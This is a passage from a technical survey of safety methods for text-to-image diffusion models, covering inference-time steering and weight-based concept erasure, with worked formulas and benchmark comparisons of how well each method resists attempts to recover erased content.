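| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

The weak setting usually removed splashes of blood but not severe injuries. The medium setting tended to put nude figures in something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings in something closer to a dress.

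#### The difference from a negative prompt

A negative prompt is a text that names what the user does not want. The sampler substitutes its prediction for the one without a prompt:

guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ, c_S) + s × [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, c_S)]

In the two cases above, this gives 0.32 + 7.5 × (−0.02) = 0.17 and 0.22 + 7.5 × 0.08 = 0.82. A negative prompt changes the value in both cases, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion changes it only where the threshold is met. A negative prompt also has no warm-up, so it usually changes the composition too. An operator who uses the negative prompt for safety also takes it away from the many users who rely on it.

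However, a negative prompt adds no computation and did about as well as the medium setting. At the maximum setting, the two methods are nearly the same. With λ = 1.0, almost every value meets the threshold, and with μ = 1 the formula reduces, apart from momentum, to ε̂(zₜ) + s × [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, c_S)], which differs from a negative prompt only in its first term. The selective behaviour that justifies the method occurs at its weaker settings, which remove less unwanted content.

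Safe Latent Diffusion also did poorly in a later test against deliberate attacks. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested it again on 1,000 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, with a vision-language model as judge. Without a defence, 36% of the pictures were safe or only partly objectionable. The maximum setting raised this to 49%, but the weak and medium settings lowered it to 26% and 32%. Kil and colleagues blame the method's use of a single description for everything unwanted, which gives a direction too vague to remove any one thing precisely. There is a separate dispute over whether different kinds of harm can share a direction at all.

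### Feedback from a model that inspects the picture

Safe Latent Diffusion estimates what is appearing from the denoiser's own predictions, without examining the picture. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) instead uses a separate, unmodified model to evaluate the emerging picture, then uses the result to correct the latent.

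After each sampling step, their method computes the clean-latent estimate and decodes it into a provisional picture. A vision-language model then receives the question "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?" The method takes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word and computes

ℓ = log P(Yes) − log P(No), p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

If P(Yes) is 0.6 and P(No) is 0.2, then ℓ = log 3 = 1.10 and p = 0.75. Whenever p exceeds 0.5, the method adds fresh noise to the latent and shifts it in the direction that lowers ℓ fastest. It finds that direction by backpropagating through the judge and the decoder, but not through the denoiser. When p is 0.5 or less, the sampler continues as normal.

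A version that needs less compute uses CLIP as the judge. It compares the provisional picture with 17 words for sexual content and with the names of 100 everyday categories, such as "apple" and "bed", and computes ℓ from the two sets of similarities. An operator can block something new by adding words to the list or to the question.

A nudity detector flagged 95.2% of the pictures that undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts. Steering the denoiser reduced this to 15.5% with CLIP as judge and 11.5% with the vision-language model, compared with 59.0% for SAFREE, which mainly edits the prompt embedding. FID on harmless captions rose only slightly, from 20.5 to 20.7 with CLIP and 21.1 with the vision-language model. The detector was a different network from the judges used for steering, so the lower rates do not merely reflect pictures optimised to satisfy those judges.

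The result for Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, is less convincing. The unsafe-output rate on the same prompts fell from 63.9% to 13.7%, but FID on harmless captions nearly doubled, from 29.0 to 56.3. Tan, Cai and Asif call this slight degradation and report that steering sometimes adds high-frequency texture to pictures. Kil and colleagues found that nudity detectors often pass meaningless noise as safe, so the low unsafe-output rate and much worse FID could partly reflect damaged pictures. But the CLIP score fell only from 32.0 to 31.3, which suggests that most pictures still matched their captions.

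### Correcting only the affected region

A nude figure may occupy a small part of a landscape, and there is no safety reason to alter the mountains. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, add small trained modules alongside the cross-attention layers of a frozen U-Net. One module compares the image features at each position with learned vectors for unsafe concepts and produces a risk map M, with values from 0 to 1. Another computes an alternative attention output Z′ from a modified version of the prompt embedding. The denoiser then continues with

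Z_new = (1 − M) × Z + M × Z′

where Z is the original attention output. At a position with a risk of 0.9, nine tenths of the output comes from the safe version. Where the risk is zero, the layer's output does not change.

Zhang and colleagues trained the safe version on pairs of pictures, one acceptable and one not, without marking where the problem was. The detector needed marked regions, but only about ten example pictures per concept. On I2P prompts, NudeNet detections fell from 586 with plain Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 212 with Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting and 55 with SafeCtrl. SafeCtrl also had the best FID of the eight safety methods on these prompts, 12.1 against 20.5 for Safe Latent Diffusion. The comparison did not include the stronger settings of Safe Latent Diffusion.

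Kil and colleagues also restrict the correction to a region, and they add a destination. Their method divides a broad category into families, such as naked bodies and sexual acts, and pairs each family with a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person". It switches on when the direction in which the prompt is pushing the denoiser becomes similar enough to the direction of the unwanted concept. From then on, it uses attention maps to find the positions that belong to each family, and at those positions adds

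s_h × (prediction for the safe counterpart − prediction for the unwanted family)

to the guided prediction, where s_h sets the strength. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, 84% of the pictures were safe or only partly objectionable, against 49% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum. Harmless pictures changed less too. Measured against pictures from the unmodified generator, FID was 6.3 instead of 18.5.

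#### Repainting instead of steering

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) pauses generation at selected steps, decodes the latent and uses a classifier to check for nudity and violence. If the classifier finds either, GuardPaint marks the riskiest 15% of the pixels, and a separate inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, generates five replacements for the marked area. The classifier scores each one, and GuardPaint accepts the best only if it is safer than the original and meets minimum scores for quality and fidelity to the prompt. It converts the repaired picture back into a latent with the right amount of noise, and generation then resumes. If no replacement qualifies, generation continues with the unsafe picture.

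With GuardPaint, the success rate of DACA, an attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt in innocent words, fell from 8.25% to 1.94% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gains on FLUX.1-dev were smaller. Prompts from SneakyPrompt succeeded 8.25% of the time there without GuardPaint and 6.99% with it. Small differences like this one are hard to interpret because Dhoot and colleagues took the undefended rates from an earlier benchmark instead of generating those pictures themselves. The classifier also missed 22% of the nude pictures in its own test set.

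### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

The methods so far describe the unwanted concept in words or with examples. Sparse autoencoders look for it among the denoiser's internal features. At each position of its working grid, a layer of the denoiser produces a vector x of, for example, 1,280 numbers, and most of these numbers have no clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

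f = TopK(W_enc × (x − b)), x̂ = W_dec × f + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices and b is a learned vector. TopK keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. If that feature corresponds to something recognisable, changing its value in f changes that aspect of the picture.

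In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) use such features to remove styles and objects. They first score each feature for the unwanted concept by taking its share of all feature activation in pictures with the concept and subtracting its share in pictures without it. A feature with shares of 4% and 0.1% scores 0.039. Most features score close to zero, and on average fewer than two were enough to identify an object.

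During generation, wherever a selected feature is more active than its average, the method multiplies it by a negative constant times the feature's usual activation on the concept. With a constant of −1 and a usual activation of 0.5, an activation of 3.0 becomes −1.5. The negative value pushes the picture away from the concept, whereas setting the feature to zero would only remove its contribution. The method also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the rest of the activation stays the same.

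Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that includes 50 artistic styles, 20 objects and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained to draw them all. Classifiers check whether the unwanted style or object is gone and whether the others are still recognisable. For styles, SAeUron averaged 97.9% over removal and preservation, the best of ten methods. For objects it averaged 83.7%, behind a method that retrains the weights and scored 94.3%. Its weak point was preserving styles after removing an object, when the classifier recognised the requested style in only 76.8% of pictures. An adversarial prefix optimised to bring back the removed concept had little effect.

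These categories are well separated, and the autoencoders learned from prompts that named each one. Nudity or violence may not break down into so few features. Two later methods try to make the features correspond more closely to concepts. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that separates the activation patterns of different concepts. The choice of layer also matters, because Cywiński and Deja needed one block for styles and another for objects.

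### What early, middle and late steps settle

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find out when a picture's contents become fixed. They trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 sampling steps.

The researchers could partly predict the image's layout from the features active at the very first step, when the clean-latent estimate still shows nothing recognisable. They predicted which area each object named in the prompt would occupy, and the predicted and actual areas overlapped by about 26% (intersection divided by union). By the middle of the run, the predictions were about as accurate as they would get.

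Tinaz and colleagues then changed the features to test their causal effect on the picture. In one experiment, they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture, where chance would succeed 25% of the time. In another, they strengthened features for a style, such as cartoon or painting, and counted a success if the picture moved closer to that style as measured by CLIP. "Early" covers the first 40% of the denoising time, "middle" the next 40% and "late" the last 20%.

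| When the change was made | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen look | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Early changes moved objects and altered the composition but did not reliably produce a style. Middle changes altered the style and left objects where they were. Late changes affected little beyond texture. The 78% in the last row is misleading because even the smallest increase in similarity counted as a success.

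The three rows are not perfectly comparable because the researchers used a strength of 4,000 to move objects early, but only 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Greater strength probably would not have made the later attempts work, since the middle ones already distorted the picture without moving anything. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) found a similar order in SDXL Turbo, a distilled few-step model, with composition before material and style. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to behave similarly but did not test any.

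In flow matching, the later a correction starts, the larger it has to be. The latent value in the earlier example, heading from −0.6 to 1.0, stands at 0.04 at t = 0.4. To finish at −1.0 instead, it needs a velocity of (−1.0 − 0.04) / 0.6 = −1.7 for the rest of the run, about the same size as the original velocity of 1.6. At t = 0.9 the value has reached 0.84, and the required velocity is (−1.0 − 0.84) / 0.1 = −18.4, which is too large for any realistic correction. The denoiser's predictions also oppose the change, because they are based on a latent in which the layout is already clear.

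For safety, content often matters more than position, and the middle steps can still change content. In one example from Tinaz and colleagues, an attempt to move a large book during the middle steps left it in place but turned a nearby teacup into a second book. Putting clothes on a figure also changes content, which is consistent with the success of Safe Latent Diffusion with a warm-up of 7 to 10 steps. If the arrangement is objectionable, as with two people in a sexual position, the correction has to start earlier.

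Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use the early steps differently in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*. They run two generations from the same noise, one with the user's prompt and one with a safe description such as "full clothing", and blend the two latents with adjustable weights. The user's prompt contributes the overall scene, and the safe description replaces the objectionable content. Their main tests used the dataset's labels to choose the safe description, so the results do not include the errors a real detector would make.

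How early a method can act also depends on what it inspects. Dhoot and colleagues report that coherent structure appears only after 70% to 80% of denoising, and they recommend checking the last two steps. Tan, Cai and Asif could recognise a celebrity at step 10 of 50. The results differ because GuardPaint decodes the latent with its remaining noise, while energy steering decodes an estimate of the clean latent. By the time GuardPaint can detect a problem, the composition has settled, and the only large change still possible is to replace part of the picture. When Dhoot and colleagues tried earlier repairs on flow-matching models, the generator partly overrode them and left blurred areas.

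### What steering costs

Steering takes time on every picture. Safe Latent Diffusion needs three predictions per step where ordinary guidance needs two, so the denoiser does 50% more work. Energy steering lengthened generation from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with a vision-language model. GuardPaint adds little time to harmless pictures, but a repair takes 7 to 8 seconds per checked step on older models and about 20 on FLUX.1-dev. SAeUron adds only about 10%. More precise steering can recover some of the time. With 10 sampling steps, Kil and colleagues' method was at least as safe as the other steering methods they tested were with 50, and more than three times as fast. Generators with few steps or distilled guidance leave less room for steering.

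Steering can change harmless pictures too, especially when a method acts on every request. Kil and colleagues tested their method without the trigger that decides when to begin. Steering at every step made pictures match their prompts less well and made them less safe. The average share of acceptable pictures over the seven I2P categories fell from 73.6% to 63.8%. A trigger limits the damage, but it can start steering when it shouldn't and alter a harmless picture, or fail to start and let an unsafe one through.

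Steering also requires some part of the system to represent the unwanted concept. Safe Latent Diffusion relies on what the generator learned in training, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all objectionable material from the training data. Their results on Stable Diffusion 2.0 weaken that advice. Its developers had filtered out sexual images before training, and filtering and steering together worked better than either alone. SAeUron can remove some concepts that were absent from its autoencoder's training data, but less accurately.

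Steering with an external judge makes the method depend on what that judge can recognise. Tan, Cai and Asif chose the ten celebrities for their identity tests partly because CLIP recognised them well, so the results provide little evidence about people CLIP does not recognise. GuardPaint's classifier has only three categories (safe, nudity and violence), so it will not detect a racist caricature.

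The generator keeps everything it has learned. Schramowski and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of their safety term would make the method produce mainly inappropriate pictures.

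## The case for changing the denoiser's weights, and whether the concept is gone

Steering protects users only while an operator runs it. Concept erasure changes the denoiser's weights so the generator no longer produces a chosen subject, style or kind of content. The change travels with the model file and needs no extra component or computation at generation time. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, consider erasure essential for downloadable models, because anyone who runs such a model can leave out a filter or a guidance term. They cite a count by Wagner and Cetinić of 40.6 million images on Civitai, a platform for sharing open image models. The share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

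Erasure also avoids having to decide when to intervene, since no classifier or trigger has to recognise a risky request. However, the operator can no longer adjust the measure, so a model made unable to draw nudes cannot draw them for medical illustrators either.

### Fine-tuning toward a negatively guided prediction

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds negative guidance into the weights. It starts with two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one that training will change. For a noisy latent zₜ and the name of the unwanted concept c_e, the frozen copy makes one prediction with the name and one without it. In the form that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give, the two predictions define a target:

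target = ε̂₀(zₜ) − η × [ε̂₀(zₜ, c_e) − ε̂₀(zₜ)]

Here ε̂₀ is the frozen copy's prediction and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training then minimises the squared difference between the target and the other copy's prediction for the concept:

‖ε̂(zₜ, c_e) − target‖²

In the earlier guidance example, the denoiser predicted 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with it, and a guidance scale of 7.5 gave 0.95. If that prompt names the concept and η is 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If training reaches this target and leaves the prediction without a prompt at 0.20, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55. Raising the guidance scale then moves the prediction further away from the concept.

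Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, object that fine-tuning the denoiser is expensive and can harm unrelated pictures. The expense is modest, at least for ESD on an older model. Fengpeng Li and colleagues measured about one hour for 1,000 training steps on a single graphics card. The harm to other pictures is the more serious objection, because nothing in the objective above refers to any other prompt. Many later methods therefore add a retention term:

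λ × ‖ε̂(zₜ, c_r) − ε̂₀(zₜ, c_r)‖²

This term, weighted by λ, penalises changes in the predictions for unrelated prompts c_r. The developers have to choose those prompts, and a small selection cannot represent everything the model can generate.

ESD can also erase too little, because it trains on one name for the concept. When Fengpeng Li and colleagues used it to erase "nudity", the model's predictions changed much more for "nudity" and "naked" than for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". On a set of prompts that always produced nudity in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the modified model still produced it 20% of the time.

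### Solving for new cross-attention weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), by some of the researchers behind ESD, replaces training with a direct calculation. The method, UCE, calculates new key and value matrices for a U-Net's cross-attention layers and leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged.

The developers make a list E of concepts to erase and a list P of concepts to preserve. Each concept to erase has an embedding c_i and a desired output v_i\*, such as the output that the old matrix gives for a harmless substitute. For each matrix, UCE looks for the W that minimises

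L(W) = Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum redirects the unwanted concepts, and the second keeps the outputs for the preserved concepts where they were. The expression is quadratic in W, so setting its derivative to zero gives an equation with a direct solution:

W = (Σ_E v_i\* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) × (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

In a small example, each embedding has two numbers and the matrix has a single row, W_old = (2, 1). The concept to erase has the embedding (1, 0). Its old output is 2 and its desired output is 0.5. The concept to preserve has the embedding (1, 1) and the output 3. The first bracket is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (3.5, 3). The second has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the first bracket by this inverse gives W = (0.5, 2.5), which produces 0.5 for the first concept and 3 for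 the second, as required.

But a third concept with the embedding (0, 1), which nobody listed, now has the output 2.5 instead of 1, because the second number in the matrix had to change to offset the change in the first. If the preserved concept had been (0, 1), which does not overlap with the erased one, the second number would have stayed at 1. Side effects therefore depend on how much the embeddings overlap and on which concepts the developers thought to protect.

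Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a short list of concepts does not determine the whole matrix, and the second bracket has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes a third term in the objective, which keeps the new matrix close to the old one and guarantees that an inverse exists. It also proposes an edit that leaves the new matrices sparse, with many entries at zero. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) instead uses the outputs of the cross-attention layers during denoising as the input to the calculation, because these reflect how the denoiser expresses a concept as well as how the text encoder describes it.

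UCE can substantially reduce unsafe output with few side effects. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the share of I2P outputs that a nudity detector flagged as unsafe from 34.7% to 8.2%. FID on harmless prompts barely changed, from 27.18 to 27.20.

### What a diffusion transformer changes

UCE relies on the prompt embedding staying the same throughout the denoiser. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. The diffusion transformers described earlier have no separate cross-attention layers, and their text tokens change from block to block, so after the first block a concept no longer has one fixed vector c_i to use in the equation.

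Single-stream blocks add another difficulty because their text and image tokens share weights, so an edit that changes how the model processes the prompt also changes how it processes the image.

ESD's objective transfers more easily because velocities can replace the noise predictions in its formula. It still needs a prediction made without a prompt, which a generator with distilled guidance may not provide. *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is an erasure method designed for flow-matching transformers.

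Zheng and colleagues' method, OPSD-Erase, avoids both the fixed embedding and the negatively guided target. It uses three kinds of prompt: one that requests the unwanted concept (c₁), a copy of it with a safe substitute (c₂), and an ordinary prompt that has nothing to do with the concept (c₃). To erase cats, c₁ might be "a photo of a cat" and c₂ "a photo of a dog". Training repeats the following steps:

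1. The model under training generates a picture from noise with the prompt c₁, and the method stores the latent at every step.
2. At each stored latent, the model takes one sampling step with c₁, while a frozen copy of the original takes one with c₂.
3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the two results.
4. The same procedure with c₃ for both copies keeps ordinary pictures as they were.

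In a flow-matching model, both copies start the step from the same latent xₜ, which cancels out, so the loss for a step from time t to t′ is

½ × (t′ − t)² × ‖v(xₜ, c₁) − v₀(xₜ, c₂)‖²

where v₀ is the frozen copy's velocity. For a model that predicts noise, the method compares the results of that model's sampling step in the same way.

Zheng and colleagues attribute incomplete erasure to the latents used in training. An edited model follows a different sampling path from the original, so training on the original's latents gives it no guidance once the paths separate. They compared four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how far each sampling step was from the safe one. For a method trained on a fixed set of the original model's images, the error grew as its path moved away from the original's. UCE's error was substantial throughout, while OPSD-Erase's stayed low.

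They also tested OPSD-Erase and their own adaptation of ESD on Z-Image, a single-stream diffusion transformer. In the table, GenEval is an automatic test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, and the best score is 100. The content rates for the first two tasks come from I2P prompts, and those for the third come from prompts that name the objects.

| Content to erase | Model | Pictures still containing it | GenEval |
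|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Original Z-Image | 10.6% | 61.2 |
| | Adapted ESD | 1.8% | 54.1 |
| | OPSD-Erase | 1.1% | 59.1 |
| All seven I2P categories | Original Z-Image | 12.2% | 61.2 |
| | Adapted ESD | 1.3% | 14.5 |
| | OPSD-Erase | 4.1% | 55.2 |
| Ten everyday objects | Original Z-Image | 76–100% | 61.2 |
| | Adapted ESD | 3–50% | 15.2 |
| | OPSD-Erase | 0% | 60.1 |

The adapted ESD had the lowest unsafe-output rate for the seven categories, but only because it ruined the generator. OPSD-Erase produced slightly more unsafe pictures but kept most of the model's ability to follow prompts. ESD's developers did not tune the adapted version, so its collapse is stronger evidence that direct transfer is risky than that the approach is limited.

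OPSD-Erase also worked better on prompts with new wording. After erasing cats with English prompts built from templates, Zheng and colleagues tried differently worded prompts, half of them in Chinese. A cat appeared in 0.5% of the pictures with OPSD-Erase, compared with 52% with the adapted ESD. In a separate test, they erased ten objects one after another, and the later edits did not bring the earlier objects back.

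The method depends on a sensible choice of substitute, and training takes more computation because the model has to keep generating pictures. Zheng and colleagues tested only written prompts, so the model might still reproduce the erased concept when a user supplies a picture of it.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

If a model edited to remove dogs responds to a request for one with a tidy picture of something else, the picture doesn't show whether the model can still draw a dog, because diffusion models produce tidy pictures even from a random string of letters. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit could lead the model to draw something else.

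Guidance-based avoidance changes how the prompt guides the denoiser. The denoiser can still generate the concept, but the concept's name no longer guides it to do so. Destruction-based removal makes images of the concept unlikely under any conditions. The prompt may still guide the denoiser toward the concept, but the model produces the closest thing it can still generate.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects (including a church, a chainsaw and a golf ball) and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). The methods included UCE and two versions of ESD, which use the approaches described above. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the U-Net more broadly. They also tested RECE, which repeats closed-form edits like those of UCE to remove what earlier rounds left behind.

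Of the other three methods, gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the denoiser becomes worse at reconstructing pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO trains against a range of difficult prompts as well as ordinary ones.

Image classifiers checked whether the pictures contained the erased concept and whether other concepts were still recognisable. With ordinary prompts, the classifiers recognised the erased concept in only 0% to 4.4% of pictures, so every method seemed to work. But many erased concepts can be brought back. The third column of the table gives the recognition rate in the recovery test that Lu and colleagues considered the strongest.

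| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, strongest recovery test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The classifiers recognised the test concepts in about 78% of the unedited model's pictures, so UCE's 75.0% indicates little damage. Gradient ascent and STEREO, which resisted recovery best overall, left unrelated concepts recognisable in only 52% to 53% of pictures. An operator who chose a method by its results on ordinary prompts would learn almost nothing about how well it resists recovery or how much it damages unrelated concepts.

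Lu and colleagues found further support for their distinction by examining what replaced the erased concept. They strengthened each edit gradually and compared the resulting pictures using CLIP. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one consistent replacement, as expected if the prompt still led to the same neighbourhood. The two ESD versions produced more varied pictures, closer to what the model generates without a prompt.

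The two categories are not clear-cut. STEREO did well in most tests, but in one the erased concept reappeared in 21.2% of pictures, against 3.2% for gradient ascent. The task-vector method also passed some tests and failed others. Results from only seven methods don't establish that destroying a concept must damage neighbouring ones. Some damage may come from how forcefully a method changes the weights.

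It is also unclear what counts as damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's, but have no general answer. Their 13 concepts do not include nudity or violence, which have less definite boundaries than an object such as a golf ball.

### Removing the visual ability itself

If a model that avoids a concept can still draw it, a method could try to retrain that ability directly. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair contains the concept, and the other is an edited copy that removes the concept but preserves the rest of the picture as far as possible. For example, a nude figure gains clothes, a celebrity gets a different face, or a Van Gogh painting becomes a realistic scene.

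The method adds noise to the latent of the first picture and calculates which noise prediction would lead to the second. Let zₜ be the noisy latent and z_ref the clean latent of the edited copy. Setting the clean-latent estimate equal to z_ref and solving for the noise gives

target = (zₜ − √ᾱₜ × z_ref) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

Suppose one value is 1.0 in the original latent and 0.4 in the edited copy. With ᾱₜ = 0.64 and a noise value of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.3. If the denoiser predicts 1.3 instead of the true noise value of 0.5, its estimate of the clean value is (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.3) / 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the edited copy.

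Training moves two predictions toward this target, one with the picture's prompt and one without any prompt:

0.5 × ‖ε̂(zₜ, c) − target‖² + 0.5 × ‖ε̂(zₜ) − target‖²

ESD's objective contains only a prediction with a prompt. When both of VisualErase's predictions reach 1.3, classifier-free guidance gives 1.3 + s × (1.3 − 1.3) = 1.3 at any scale, because the prompt no longer adds anything to the prediction. But the prediction without a prompt is used to generate every guided image, so changing it could affect everything the model generates. To limit this, a retention term keeps the model's predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's.

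Xiang and colleagues tested their erasure method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using one style, one celebrity and nudity. Across seven kinds of test that try to recover an erased concept, the highest recovery rate was 0% for Van Gogh's style, 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity. With STEREO, another erasure method, the recovery rate for Van Gogh's style was at most 4% in the six tests that work through prompts or embeddings, but 46% in the one that does not use text. This supports Lu and colleagues' argument that an edit can stop a prompt from producing a concept while leaving the model able to generate it.

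Harmless pictures changed little by the usual measures. Erasing Van Gogh's style raised FID from 14.0 to 14.7 and lowered the CLIP score from 26.6 to 26.5. But building the pairs takes work, and the method needs an editor that can remove the concept cleanly. Removing a face or a bare chest is easier than removing harassment, which may depend on how the people in the picture relate to one another.

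### Whether robust erasure avoids the trade-off

Fengpeng Li and colleagues argue that the conflict between robustness and preservation comes largely from a poor choice of target. Their method, AEGIS, keeps ESD's negatively guided target but calculates it from a different vector. ESD starts from one word, such as "nudity", which may lie at the edge of a family of related meanings. AEGIS adjusts a vector during training so that it lies near the centre of that family. Moving the model's predictions away from the centre should affect the whole family while changing the weights less.

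AEGIS also trains against difficult variants of the prompt, and it limits how far the weights θ can move from their original values θ₀. Its retention loss is

½ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

This needs no collection of harmless prompts, so it doesn't favour the concepts that a developer happened to include. But the gradient of this loss, g_r = θ − θ₀, often conflicts with the erasure gradient g_e. When the two point in opposing directions, AEGIS uses the combined gradient

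g = g_e − ω × (⟨g_e, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

where ⟨g_e, g_r⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients, negative in a conflict, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Take g_e = (2, 1) and g_r = (−1, 0), so that the inner product is −2. With ω = 0, the gradient is simply (2, 1). With ω = 1, it is (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0) = (0, 1), which has no component along g_r. The model can still change at that point, but a small step takes it no further from the original weights. Early training therefore concentrates on erasure, and later training limits further damage.

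The table gives results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The success rates are the lowest and highest across three automated attacks. The SalUn method updates only the weights that most influence the concept.

| Method | Success rate of attacks | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83–100% | 16.7 |
| UCE | 33–94% | 17.1 |
| ESD | 70–88% | 18.2 |
| STEREO | 7–46% | 18.3 |
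| SalUn | 7–20% | 33.6 |
| AEGIS | 4–12% | 17.4 |

AEGIS was the most robust method here and changed FID less than ESD or STEREO. The new target accounts for much of the gain. Removing it raised the success rate of one attack from 8% to 52%. Without the adjustment for conflicting gradients, the rate was 26% and FID worsened to 19.8.

Fengpeng Li and colleagues acknowledge that robust erasure still leaves the model less useful than the original, and training took about two hours, twice as long as ESD. The damage depends on the concept. Erasing churches raised FID from 16.7 to 19.1, and the most successful attack still worked 28% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and training set, the attacks recovered nudity 13% to 36% of the time, about three times as often as on version 1.4. Li and colleagues suggest that concepts are more entangled in the newer model,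 but they did not test this explanation separately.

The results also do not settle the trade-off that Lu and colleagues found, because the two groups measured preservation differently. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the classifiers recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of STEREO's pictures, against 75.0% for UCE, although STEREO's FID of 18.3 looks harmless. The two groups erased different concepts, so their results are not directly comparable. Fengpeng Li and colleagues report no recognition rate for unrelated concepts, so AEGIS may have a similar problem that its FID does not reveal.

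Robustness figures for the same method vary between research groups. For Van Gogh's style on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Fengpeng Li and colleagues report that two attacks succeeded against STEREO 48% and 30% of the time, while Xiang and colleagues report 0% for both. Different training settings, prompts or attack implementations could explain the gap. Rankings within one paper are therefore more informative than success rates from different papers, although each group ranks its own method first.

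### Whether erasure lasts

Users often fine-tune a downloaded model to draw a particular person, product or style. Later fine-tuning can weaken erasure, even when its subject is unrelated to the erased concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes judging erasure by how well it lasts, as well as by its immediate effect and side effects.

They looked for an explanation in the attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer. Some heads keep nearly the same outputs when a model is fine-tuned. In erased models, these heads stayed closer to their original behaviour after fine-tuning than the others did. An edit that relies on them may therefore be easier to undo by accident.

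SHACE identifies 30 stable heads in the U-Net's cross-attention layers and keeps their weights fixed during erasure, so only the rest of the network changes. Its objective is close to ESD's, but it uses training pictures of the concept and replaces the single concept name with a mixture of several related prompts.

Jun Li and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion using two methods, SHACE and ESD, and measured how often ordinary prompts still produced a gun. Before further fine-tuning, the rate was 0% for SHACE and 2% for ESD. After three common kinds of fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, it rose to 2–6% for SHACE and 6–24% for ESD. Removing the protection for stable heads raised the rate after one kind of fine-tuning from 6% to 34%.

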